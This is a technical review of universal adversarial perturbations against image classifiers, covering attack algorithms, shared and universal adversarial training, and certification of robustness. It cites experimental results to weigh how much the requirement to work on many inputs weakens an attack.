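# Universal adversarial perturbations and patches: what happens to an attack that must work on many inputs

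## Attacks on one input, on many inputs and on the weights

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called the weights. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the network return a wrong label. The change is usually so small that a person would still give the right one.

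The earliest methods computed a new alteration for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that alters the label of most photographs. A patch is a visible, localised pattern that replaces part of the image, such as a sticker on a table, and it has to work in many scenes and positions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies these attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker changes only the input to the trained network.

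Unlike an attack on a single picture, a universal perturbation or patch must work on many inputs. Training puts the same requirement on the weights, since one set of weights must work on the whole training set. Training sometimes ends in an exploit, a solution that scores well on the objective by using a flaw in the system without doing the intended task. Suppose every photograph of a horse in a training set carries the same photographer's watermark. Weights that respond to the watermark will score very well on "horse" without responding to the horses themselves.

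Classifiers are a convenient place to test whether an exploit becomes less extreme when it must work on many inputs, because a researcher can compute attacks on the same network with and without that requirement and compare them.

### What a classifier computes

To the network a picture $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as

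$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)), \qquad C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i .$$

$Z(x)$ is a list of raw scores, called logits, with one per class. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, so an attack only has to make another class's logit overtake the highest one. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) treats the whole list of logits as a description of the features that the network has detected in its input, whereas most work looks only at the top logit.

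A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which with a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. In the example above, the loss is about 0.41 if the correct class is the top one and about 2.41 if it is the bottom one.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of slopes that shows whether raising each weight would raise or lower the loss. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the same information for each pixel value. Backpropagation computes both. Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* makes the point that attacking a model repeats the training procedure but changes the input instead of the weights. This kind of attack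 requires the model's weights or a sufficiently similar substitute network.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A linear classifier, for example, computes one score $w \cdot x$ and picks one of two labels by whether the score is positive. Adding a change $\delta$ to the picture shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the largest upward shift is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which comes from setting $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ so that every entry pushes the score up. With 150,528 entries, each weight 0.01 in size and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that shift is about 15. A random pattern of plus and minus 0.01 would typically shift the score by only about 0.04, because its contributions nearly all cancel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014)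 argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for this to explain their weakness too, but later researchers have found that explanation incomplete.

In the linear case, the gradient is $w$ for every picture, so the best perturbation towards a given label is also the same for every picture, and an attack computed on one picture is already the best universal one. In a deep network, the gradient varies from picture to picture, which is the only reason a shared perturbation can be less effective than one computed for each picture.

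### Budgets and targets

An attack needs a limit, or the attacker could simply swap in another picture. The limit, or budget, is the largest perturbation allowed, and two norms do most of the measuring:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the overall length of the change. The two norms can rank a pair of perturbations in opposite orders. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10/255, a common L-infinity budget for universal perturbations, has an L-infinity norm of 0.04 and an L2 norm of about 15. A pattern that changes only one value, from 0 to 1, has a norm of 1 on both measures. The typical L2 distance between two photographs in ImageNet, the standard large collection, is about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay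 on adversarial examples and AI alignment. Carlini and Wagner warn that no such norm perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person. This matters a good deal for patches, which change pixel values greatly but may still look like ordinary stickers to a passer-by.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network returns a label the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. The difficulty depends on the label, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish between a target picked at random, the easiest target and the hardest. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are therefore not directly comparable.

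### Projected gradient descent on one image

The usual method for finding perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard test of a network's robustness. For an untargeted attack under an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, PGD runs as follows.

1. Pick a starting perturbation $\delta$ at random inside the budget.
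2. Run the network on $x + \delta$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Throw away the size of each slope and keep its sign. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget: cut any entry of $\delta$ above $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon$, and lift any entry below $-\varepsilon$ up to $-\varepsilon$. Also trim $x + \delta$ so that it stays a valid picture, with values from 0 to 1.
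5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi_S$ for the projection onto the set $S$ of allowed perturbations, each round computes

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\!\left[\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\right)\right].$$

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, an upward step takes a pixel change of +7/255 to +9/255, and the projection returns it to +8/255. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks all of $\delta$ by a common factor if its L2 norm exceeds the budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Attackers often repeat the procedure from several random starts and keep the best result.

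PGD is a search that is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, therefore treat what it finds as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. If a universal attack is less effective than a single-input one, the reason may be that one perturbation has to work on many inputs, or that the search was weaker.

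### The three optimisation problems

The only change needed to turn PGD into a universal attack is in step 2, which now adds the same $\delta$ to many pictures and uses the average of their gradients. When there are too many pictures to process at once, the algorithm draws a new batch each round. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) calls the pictures used to optimise $\delta$ the base set, and tests the result on other pictures.

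Here are the problems alongside ordinary training. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the pictures come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

| | Objective | What the optimiser chooses | What stays fixed | Inputs the choice must serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-input attack | $\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ | A change $\delta$ for this picture | The weights and the picture | One |
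| Universal perturbation | $\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$ | One change $\delta$ for all pictures | The weights | All of $\mathcal{D}$, by way of the base set |
| Training | $\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$ | The weights $\theta$ | The network's layout | All of $\mathcal{D}$, by way of the training set |

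The step from the top row to the middle one is a matter of where the maximum sits. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, spell it out. Attack every picture separately and average the damage, and you have an average of maxima, which falls apart into independent small problems. The universal attack is a maximum of an average, and it does not fall apart, because each candidate $\delta$ has to go through every picture before anyone can score it. (It also can never reach a higher average loss than the separate attacks do.)

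The problems in the middle and bottom rows are closely alike. Both use gradient steps to tune one long list of numbers on an average over many examples, and in both the result has to work on examples that the optimiser never used. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes some attack methods that treat the perturbation as if it were network weights and optimise it with standard training software. The opposite signs matter less than they seem to, since a targeted universal attack also minimises a loss. One real difference is that a perturbation has to stay inside $S$, while ordinary training sets no comparable limit on how far the weights may move. Another is that a perturbation changes the input rather than the weights.

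Maximizing the average loss also doesn't always change the most labels. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so a universal attack can produce an enormous loss on a few pictures and leave the others correctly labelled. Suppose one perturbation produces losses of 10 and 0.1 on two pictures and another produces 2 and 2. The first has the higher average, but the second has probably changed both labels. Mummadi and colleagues cap each picture's loss at $-\log 0.2$, about 1.6, which gives the second perturbation the higher average. Single-input attacks don't have this problem, so a universal attack without a cap may look weak for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of finding one perturbation that works on many pictures.

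### Three measures of extremeness

An exploit can be "less extreme" in three ways. It can need a larger change, work less reliably, or look more like what a person would count as evidence for the output. Faint static that made a classifier label any photograph "ostrich" would be extreme in all three ways.

Attackers trade size against reliability, since a larger size limit can only give them more options. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues include both in their definition of a universal perturbation, which must keep its norm under a set limit and change the label on at least a set share of pictures. Either figure is of little use without the other. The survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that some attack methods look for the smallest change that flips the label, while others, including PGD, fix the size limit and do as much damage as they can within it.

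The fooling rate of a universal perturbation is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, count incorrect predictions instead, which gives a different number whenever the network was already wrong about some of the clean inputs. Targeted attacks are measured by the attack success rate, the share of inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. A 90% rate is a much stronger result for a universal perturbation than for single-input attacks, because the same pattern must work on 90% of the inputs, whereas single-input attacks can use a different perturbation for each one.

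Resemblance is the hardest to define, and no norm measures it. It concerns what the pattern depicts, not whether people can see it at its true strength, and researchers usually magnify a perturbation before looking at it. Park and colleagues add two tests that rely less on general impressions. In the first, they cut random pieces out of a perturbation, measure how well each piece works alone, and check whether the most effective pieces are also the ones that look like the target class. In the second, they shift the perturbation horizontally or vertically and measure how much of its effect remains, reasoning that human vision tolerates such shifts. The shifting test seems to be weaker evidence of meaning, since a repetitive texture that depicts nothing could pass it.

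One of these measures can change without the others. Requiring an attack to work on many inputs might quadruple the budget but leave the pattern looking like static, making the exploit less extreme only in size. Or the budget and success rate might stay the same while a faint dog's head appears in the noise.

### Three readings

Researchers have offered three accounts of what the shared requirement does, and more than one could be true.

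On one account, an attack is weaker when it must use the same perturbation on many inputs. Park and colleagues describe universality as a constraint on the perturbation, and Mummadi and colleagues observe that the most damaging change usually differs from picture to picture, so a single bounded change has to be a compromise. An attack on many inputs should then need a larger perturbation or fail more often, and it should do worse as the inputs become more varied.

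Another explanation is that most images share one weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues locate it in the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible pictures where the label switches. They argue that the boundary has a similar orientation near different photographs, so one step in the right direction crosses it for most of them. If so, an attack could work on thousands of inputs and still be nearly as extreme as an attack on a single input.

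On the remaining account, universal perturbations act as features. Zhang and colleagues propose that such a perturbation contains its own evidence for a class, by the network's measure, and that the photograph underneath behaves like noise. If so, requiring a perturbation to work on many inputs would mainly affect its resemblance to the target class, by favouring patterns that the network classifies as that class against any background. Whether a person would recognise the class in those patterns depends on how closely the network's features match human ones.

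## The case that sharing weakens an attack

An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each picture can always use the universal attacker's fixed pattern, and can replace it with something better wherever it fails. Requiring one perturbation to work on many inputs therefore never makes an attack stronger. Mummadi and colleagues, and Xu and Singh, argue that it makes the attack considerably weaker, and that a network can learn to resist a shared attack while losing much less ordinary accuracy than it would by learning to resist single-input attacks.

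### Three risks in order

Mummadi and colleagues compare three averages of the loss. Expected risk, $\rho_{exp}$, is the average on clean pictures. Universal risk, $\rho_{uni}$, is the average under the worst single perturbation for the whole distribution. Adversarial risk, $\rho_{adv}$, is the average when every picture gets its own worst perturbation. For any network, and any set $S$ of allowed perturbations that includes the option of changing nothing,

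$$\rho_{exp} \le \rho_{uni} \le \rho_{adv}.$$

The left inequality holds because $\delta = 0$ is in $S$ and gives the expected risk, so the worst perturbation in $S$ gives at least that much. The right inequality holds because the loss from any shared perturbation $\delta$ in $S$ is, on each picture, at most the loss from that picture's own worst perturbation. The average loss under $\delta$ is therefore at most $\rho_{adv}$, and this is true of every $\delta$ in $S$, including the most damaging one.

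All three risks differ in a simple example. Each input is a single number, and the classifier answers "plus" for numbers above zero and "minus" for the rest. The two inputs are +1, whose correct label is "plus", and −1, whose correct label is "minus". The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the budget is 1.5.

Without an attack, the classifier labels both inputs correctly, so the expected risk is 0. Separate attacks subtract 1.5 from the input at +1 and add 1.5 to the input at −1, which flips both labels and raises the adversarial risk to 1. A shared perturbation would have to be −1 or lower to flip the label at +1, and above +1 to flip the label at −1. It can't be both, so it flips at most one label, and the universal risk is 1/2 even with a larger budget.

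This example favors the argument because it has only two classes and the inputs have to move in opposite directions. If there are instead $c$ equally common classes and a shared perturbation pushes every picture into the same one, the classifier is wrong on all but $1/c$ of the pictures. That is 90% error with ten classes and 99.9% with the thousand classes of ImageNet, so conflict between labels can explain very little of any weakness of shared perturbations on ImageNet.

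The gap can also be zero. If both inputs are at +1, a single perturbation of −1.5 flips them both, so the universal and adversarial risks are equal. The ordering of the risks holds whether all of a network's pictures have the same weakness or no two do. The theorem therefore gives only the direction of the gap, and its size has to be measured in experiments.

### Groups of 1, 2, 4 and more

Between one picture and all pictures there are intermediate cases. Mummadi and colleagues take a batch of $d$ pictures, split it into groups of $s$ that they call heaps, and compute one perturbation for each heap. Heaps of one picture are ordinary single-input attacks. Let $R_s$ be the average loss with heaps of $s$ pictures, so that $R_1$ is the adversarial risk. They show that doubling the heap size can only lower this risk or leave it unchanged:

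$$R_1 \ge R_2 \ge R_4 \ge \dots \ge R_d \ge \rho_{uni}.$$

The proof reuses the copying argument. Suppose two pairs of inputs are merged into a group of four. The perturbation shared by all four is also available for each pair, so the best perturbation for a pair does at least as much damage to that pair as the shared one. The ordering of risks by group size requires every larger group to be a union of smaller ones and the attack to get close to the optimum on each group. If the search is poor, the measured risks could come out in any order.

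Suppose the toy classifier faces a large population with half its inputs at +1 and half at −1, divided into heaps at random. One perturbation can flip whichever side has the majority in its heap. The average risk is 1 for single inputs, 0.75 for heaps of two, 0.69 for heaps of four, 0.64 for heaps of eight and about 0.55 for heaps of 64, which is near the universal limit of 0.5. Most of the drop comes early, because a small heap often contains inputs that agree.

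### Why a shared perturbation loses strength

Sharing weakens an attack partly because the inputs compete. Mummadi and colleagues describe them as pulling the perturbation in different directions. A universal attack follows the average of the inputs' gradients, and where those gradients point in opposing directions, they cancel. In the toy example, with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the two gradients at $\delta = 0$ are equal and opposite, so gradient descent starting there would never move. A random start avoids this, but the search then improves the attack on one input while worsening it on the other.

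Competition between pictures is also why each picture's loss needs a cap. Without one, a few pictures can determine the whole perturbation. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) proposed a cap in *Universal Adversarial Training* at about the same time as Mummadi and colleagues, and tested its effect. On Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, the universal attack was more effective with each picture's loss capped at 9 than with no cap.

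The search method also matters, because a poor one would considerably overstate how much sharing weakens an attack. Shafahi and colleagues attacked one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Plain stochastic gradient steps left it with 42.56% accuracy, while three other standard optimisers brought it down to between 13% and 14%. On ImageNet, they ran their method and the older one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for ten passes over the same 5,000 pictures. The older method left Inception-V1 with 40.7% accuracy, and theirs left it with 19.8%.

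The other mechanism is that a universal perturbation can only add evidence for the wrong answer, while an attack on a known picture can also weaken the evidence for the right one. Mummadi and colleagues illustrate this with a street scene. The single-input perturbation adds traces of vegetation from the target scene and fades the edges of some real windowsills. A universal perturbation can't fade those edges, because whoever computed it did not know where the windowsills would be. It compensates by adding stronger patterns.

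This is a good explanation, and it covers cases that conflict between labels does not. Even if every picture is meant to end up with the same wrong label, the attack still has to erase different details in each one. But the evidence for it is thin. Mummadi and colleagues offered it as a possible explanation, based on illustrations, and did not measure how much of a single-input attack's power comes from erasing details.

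### What it costs to resist

If shared attacks are weaker than single-input attacks, a network should be able to resist them while losing less accuracy on clean pictures. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which each training step first attacks the pictures in the batch and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. Training usually minimizes $\sigma\rho_{adv} + (1-\sigma)\rho_{exp}$, where $\sigma$ is the weight given to the attacked pictures. Since $\rho_{uni} \le \rho_{adv}$, training against single-input attacks also limits the universal risk. But it trains the network against stronger attacks than necessary, which reduces its accuracy on clean pictures.

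Mummadi and colleagues replace $\rho_{adv}$ with the heap risk and call the method shared adversarial training. It takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training because the computer processes all the heaps in a batch in parallel. They measure a network's robustness as the smallest budget at which a universal perturbation makes it get 75% of pictures wrong. They find this budget by binary search, running a new attack at each budget they try. On CIFAR-10, each attack takes 200 steps on a base set of 5,000 pictures and is tested on 512 others. All budgets in the rest of this discussion of training are L-infinity budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

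Every such number is an upper bound on the perturbation size needed. An attack succeeded at that size, but a better search might find a smaller perturbation that also works.

The undefended network had 93.25% clean accuracy and a universal robustness of 14.9. The most telling comparison in the results holds the training budget at 8 and $\sigma$ at 0.5, and changes only the number of pictures per perturbation:

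| Pictures sharing each training perturbation | Clean accuracy | Budget needed for 75% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.44% | 42.3 |
| 8 | 90.11% | 36.6 |
| 64 | 91.99% | 29.9 |

The heap chain predicts this pattern. As more pictures share a perturbation, the attack in training gets weaker, so it reduces accuracy less but also adds less robustness. A fair comparison therefore requires a larger training budget for the shared version. With heaps of 64 and a training budget of 14, the network reached a robustness of 44.1 at 90% clean accuracy, almost three times that of the undefended network. Ordinary adversarial training gave a robustness about 5 lower at the same clean accuracy.

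That advantage of 5 deserves some caution. Among the networks given ordinary adversarial training with $\sigma = 0.5$, the measured robustness went from 55.8 to 93.3 and back down to 63.8 as the training budget rose from 18 to 22 to 26. Some of that may be real variation between training runs, but a search that sometimes misses effective perturbations would produce the same rise and fall.

The second test used 200 classes of ImageNet, with 258,601 training pictures and 10,000 for validation. The undefended network had 77.57% accuracy and a robustness of 8.4. Training with heaps of 32 raised the robustness to about 15 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 at 72.74% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training, which involves no sharing, achieved much of the same gain, with a robustness of 20.2 at 74.83% accuracy and 23.9 at 71.84%.

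Shafahi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at the same perturbation budget. Their universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation throughout. Each round adjusts the weights once to lower the loss, then adjusts the perturbation once to raise it, which takes roughly twice as much computation as normal training. Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated so gradually could keep up with the changing weights. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

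| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Against single-input attacks (PGD) | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Against universal attacks | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Training to resist universal attacks lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points, compared with 8 points for training to resist single-input attacks. The contrast was greater on ImageNet with a budget of 10, where, according to Shafahi and colleagues, no model of the time could resist single-input attacks at all. Universal training raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older classifier, under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. For ResNet-101, a larger network, accuracy under universal attack rose from 7.23% to 74.43%. Shafahi and colleagues also note that single-input attacks often do considerable damage to ordinary ImageNet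 classifiers with a budget of 2, while researchers usually give universal attacks a budget of 10.

These experiments show that universal attacks are easier to resist, which is indirect evidence that they are weaker. Only the third experiment of Mummadi and colleagues measures both kinds of attack on the same networks. It uses Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network must label every pixel as road, pedestrian, building and so on. The attacker picks one target scene and tries to make the network output that scene's labels for any input picture. The attack counts as a success if, on average, at least 95% of the pixels match the target labels.

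| Network | Universal budget needed | Single-input budget needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.9 | about 2.75 | about 7 |
| Adversarial training | 62.5 | 11 | about 6 |
| Shared adversarial training | 111.7 | 5.9 | about 19 |

(The figure of 2.75 follows from the report that 11 was a fourfold increase.) On the ordinary network, a perturbation that had to work on every picture needed to be about seven times as large as one made for a single picture. Every picture had the same target, so conflict between labels can't be the reason. The remaining explanations are that the gradients of a deep network differ from picture to picture, or that a universal perturbation can't erase what is already in each picture.

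The bottom row fits the account of adding and erasing. After shared training, the network was very hard to fool with added patterns but much easier to fool with an attack that could also weaken what was already there. The results could also arise because ordinary adversarial training uses single-input attacks and so protects better against them. The two networks also had different training budgets, 8 for ordinary adversarial training and 30 for the shared kind, because Mummadi and colleagues matched them on clean performance. All six numbers are upper bounds found by attacks, and the universal ones come from a test on only 16 pictures. If the universal search fell further short of its optimum than the single-input search did, the true ratios are smaller.

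Shared training also improved robustness to single-input attacks, doubling that figure from about 2.75 to 5.9. Shafahi and colleagues likewise found that universal training made networks more robust to single-input attacks when the perturbation was updated strongly enough.

A budget of 111.7 lets a pixel change by up to 44% of its full range. On the Cityscapes network with shared training, the universal perturbation plainly shows the target scene and obscures the original. Some of the CIFAR-10 perturbations hide a cat so completely that a person could not label the picture either. It is odd to count the network's output as a mistake in these cases. The attack is less extreme because the perturbation is larger and because the altered image looks much like the scene whose labels the network outputs.

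### Proofs that no shared perturbation exists

An attack can only show that a network is breakable, while certification can prove that it is robust on a given input. A verifier computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every perturbation in the budget. If the worst case within those bounds still gives the right label, no attack within the budget can succeed on that input. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which this works, and it is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack because the verifier's bounds are usually looser than the network's true output range.

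Most verifiers handle one input at a time. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method for certifying robustness to universal perturbations. Certifying each image separately underestimates this robustness because it ignores that the attacker must use the same perturbation on every image.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, built a more precise verifier, called RACoon, and its central formula is a neat statement of why sharing matters. Call the margin of picture $i$ the amount by which its correct label beats a rival. The verifier first finds a linear function of the perturbation, with slopes $L_i$ and value $a_i$ at zero, that never exceeds this margin. It then takes a weighted average over $n$ pictures, with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to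 1. The lowest value that a perturbation with budget $\varepsilon$ can give that average is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i a_i \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_j \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i L_i[j]\Big| ,$$

where $j$ runs over the pixel values. If $G$ is zero or more for some choice of weights, the margins can't all be negative together, so no perturbation fools all $n$ pictures. The part after the minus sign is the damage the attacker can do. Where the slopes of different pictures have opposite signs, they cancel inside the absolute value and the damage shrinks.

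In the toy example the margins are $1+\delta$ and $1-\delta$. A budget of 1.5 can lower either margin to −0.5, so a verifier that handles one input at a time can certify neither. With equal weights, the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel, and $G = 1$ for any budget. At least one input is therefore always classified correctly, and the certified accuracy is 50%.

Banerjee and Singh certified real networks on random sets of 20 handwritten digits from MNIST or 10 pictures from CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. For one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 6/255, certified accuracy rose from 17% when each input was certified separately to 39% when the perturbation had to be the same for every input in the set. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, it rose from 80.5% to 93.5%. Both networks were trained to be easy to certify. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary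 training, at a budget of 1/255, it rose only from 52% to 58%.

These gains do not cleanly measure how much sharing weakens an attack. RACoon also tightens its bounds as it runs, which accounts for some of the improvement. On the network that went from 17% to 39%, the earlier method of Zeng and colleagues, which uses the shared constraint only at the input, stayed at 17%. The input-by-input verifier can also fail on a picture even when no attack on it exists.

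Xu and Singh use the shared constraint in training. They start from the perturbations and count how many inputs each one fools. A $k$-common perturbation is one that fools at least $k$ inputs. Let $C(k)$ be the set of all such perturbations within the budget. Let $\mathcal{E}(k)$ be the average loss if the attacker can choose separately for each picture, but only from $C(k)$. If the worst universal perturbation fools $\kappa^*$ inputs, their theorem is that

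$$\rho_{uni} \le \mathcal{E}(\kappa^*) \le \mathcal{E}(\kappa^*-1) \le \dots \le \mathcal{E}(1).$$

The worst universal perturbation is in $C(\kappa^*)$, so an attacker who can choose a perturbation from that set for each picture does at least as well on every picture as one who always uses the universal perturbation. A perturbation that fools $k$ inputs also fools $k-1$ of them, so the set grows as $k$ falls, and the attainable loss cannot fall. At $k = 1$ the attack is essentially a single-input attack.

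The bound can be loose. In the toy example, the best shared perturbation fools one input, so $\kappa^*$ is 1 and the only available bound is $\mathcal{E}(1) = 1$, twice the true universal risk. Nobody can compute $\kappa^*$ on a real dataset, and the bound may fail for $k$ larger than $\kappa^*$. Xu and Singh settle for $k = 2$, reasoning that if no perturbation fools two inputs, universal attacks are no threat to the network anyway.

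That choice has a useful consequence. Any perturbation that fools a given picture and at least one other must, by definition, be among the perturbations that fool some other picture. To protect a picture against shared attacks, it is therefore enough to train it on perturbations that work on the others. Their algorithm, CITRUS, does so in batches of five:

1. Compute a single-input attack for each of the five pictures.
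2. Add to each picture the perturbations of the other four, and leave out its own.
3. Draw a small box around each of these altered pictures, to stand for the attack region nearby.
4. Pass the whole box through the network as a range of possible values, and adjust the weights so that the correct label wins across the range.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, leaving out each picture's own perturbation raised standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on clean pictures, from 50.24% to 63.12%. Certified accuracy against universal perturbations fell only from 40.06% to 39.88%. Defending each picture against its own worst attack had therefore lowered standard accuracy by about 13 points and raised certified accuracy by about a fifth of a point.

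This is perhaps the best evidence that sharing weakens an attack, because it suggests that the changes that do the most damage on one picture are mostly not the ones that do damage on its neighbours. Xu and Singh also recorded the losses directly near the end of a training run, and the loss from a picture's own attack region was far larger than the losses from the other four regions combined. But that network had been learning to resist borrowed perturbations, which should therefore have done little harm by then, so the result may not hold for an ordinary network.

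Compared with earlier certified training methods, which all train models to resist single-input attacks, CITRUS had the highest standard accuracy in all five settings tested and the highest certified accuracy in three. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy among the earlier methods was 41.57%, from a method with a standard accuracy of 52.38%.

Certification also guarantees far less robustness than earlier tests suggested. Xu and Singh ran the verifier on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, again at 8/255. Certified accuracy was 0.87% for universal adversarial training, 1.51% for a later variant that uses a separate perturbation for each class, and 0.0% for PGD training. Shafahi and colleagues had reported 91.6% accuracy under universal attack for a network with the same clean accuracy, 94.28%, as the one certified at 0.87%. If these are the same network, which seems likely,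 its true accuracy against the worst universal perturbation is between about 1% and 92%.

The 1% is not evidence that the network is broken, because the verifier's bounds get very loose on networks that weren't trained to keep them tight. No one has shown a universal perturbation that brings this network's accuracy anywhere near 1%. Still, much of the apparent safety of such networks is unproved. The safety suggested by Mummadi and colleagues' upper bounds is also unproved, since those bounds all depend on the strength of one family of attacks. CITRUS's 39.88% is proved, but the method loses about 30 points of clean accuracy.

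Xu and Singh certified sets of only five pictures at a time, but their certificates are still valid for a perturbation that has to work on the whole dataset. Within each set of five, the worst perturbation for the dataset can't fool more pictures than the worst perturbation for that set. Adding up the certified figures over all the sets therefore gives a lower bound on accuracy against any single perturbation used on the whole dataset. Zeng and colleagues add a statistical version, which uses a certified random batch to give error bounds for the whole population.

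Small sets make the figure pessimistic, because the attacker can in effect choose a new perturbation for every five pictures. In the toy population, half at +1 and half at −1, exact certification of random sets of five would give an average accuracy of 31%, while the true accuracy against a universal attack is 50%. So the certified results may well understate how much protection the shared constraint gives, and they can't show how an attack weakens as the number of pictures grows from five to five thousand.

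Better verifiers could narrow the range. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, argue that earlier verifiers for universal perturbations were imprecise because they computed their bounds only once. RABBit splits a problem it can't settle into smaller cases and computes tighter bounds on each, a strategy called branch and bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, still describe verification across several inputs as "much underexplored" compared with single-input verification. Their own verifier splits cases according to the difference between two runs of the network, which they expect to be more efficient than RABBit's approach. They tested it on small networks and on a different property, whether similar inputs always get similar outputs. Banerjee and Singh say that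 RACoon, like other verifiers with firm guarantees, does not scale to ImageNet-sized networks, so the evidence about shared perturbations on those networks still comes from attacks.

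## The case that most images share the same weakness

A perturbation shared across images can never do more damage than separate ones chosen for each image. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued in 2016 that it may do nearly as much if the decision boundary has a similar orientation near most images.

### How the 2016 algorithm works

The universal version of PGD averages gradients over a batch of images. The 2016 algorithm processes the images one at a time and builds the perturbation $v$ by adding up small changes.

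1. Choose a base set, a budget and a target fooling rate, and start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next picture $x_i$. If adding $v$ already changes its label, leave $v$ alone and move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$, measured by the L2 norm, that changes the label of $x_i + v$.
4. Add the push to $v$, and project the result back into the budget.
5. After each pass through the base set, measure the share of pictures that $v$ fools. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise start another pass.

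Step 3 is a single-input attack, and the algorithm uses one called DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear near the current picture. The distance to the boundary with a rival class $k$ is then

$$\frac{|Z_k(x) - Z_c(x)|}{\|\nabla Z_k(x) - \nabla Z_c(x)\|_2},$$

where $c$ is the current label. DeepFool computes this for every rival class and steps straight to the nearest boundary. Since the network is not really linear, it then recomputes the distances and steps again until the label changes. The method is greedy, so the push it finds is small but not certain to be the smallest.

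Suppose the algorithm must find one $v$ that changes the labels of two pictures with two pixels each. Picture A changes label once $v$ has moved it 1 unit in the direction (1, 0), and picture B once $v$ has moved it 1 unit in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm starts with A and sets $v$ to (1, 0). This also moves B 0.6 units in B's direction, so B needs another 0.4, which is a push of (0.24, 0.32). The total, (1.24, 0.32), has a length of 1.28 and changes both labels. If the two directions had been at right angles, the push for A would not have moved B in B's direction, and the total would have had a length of 1.41.

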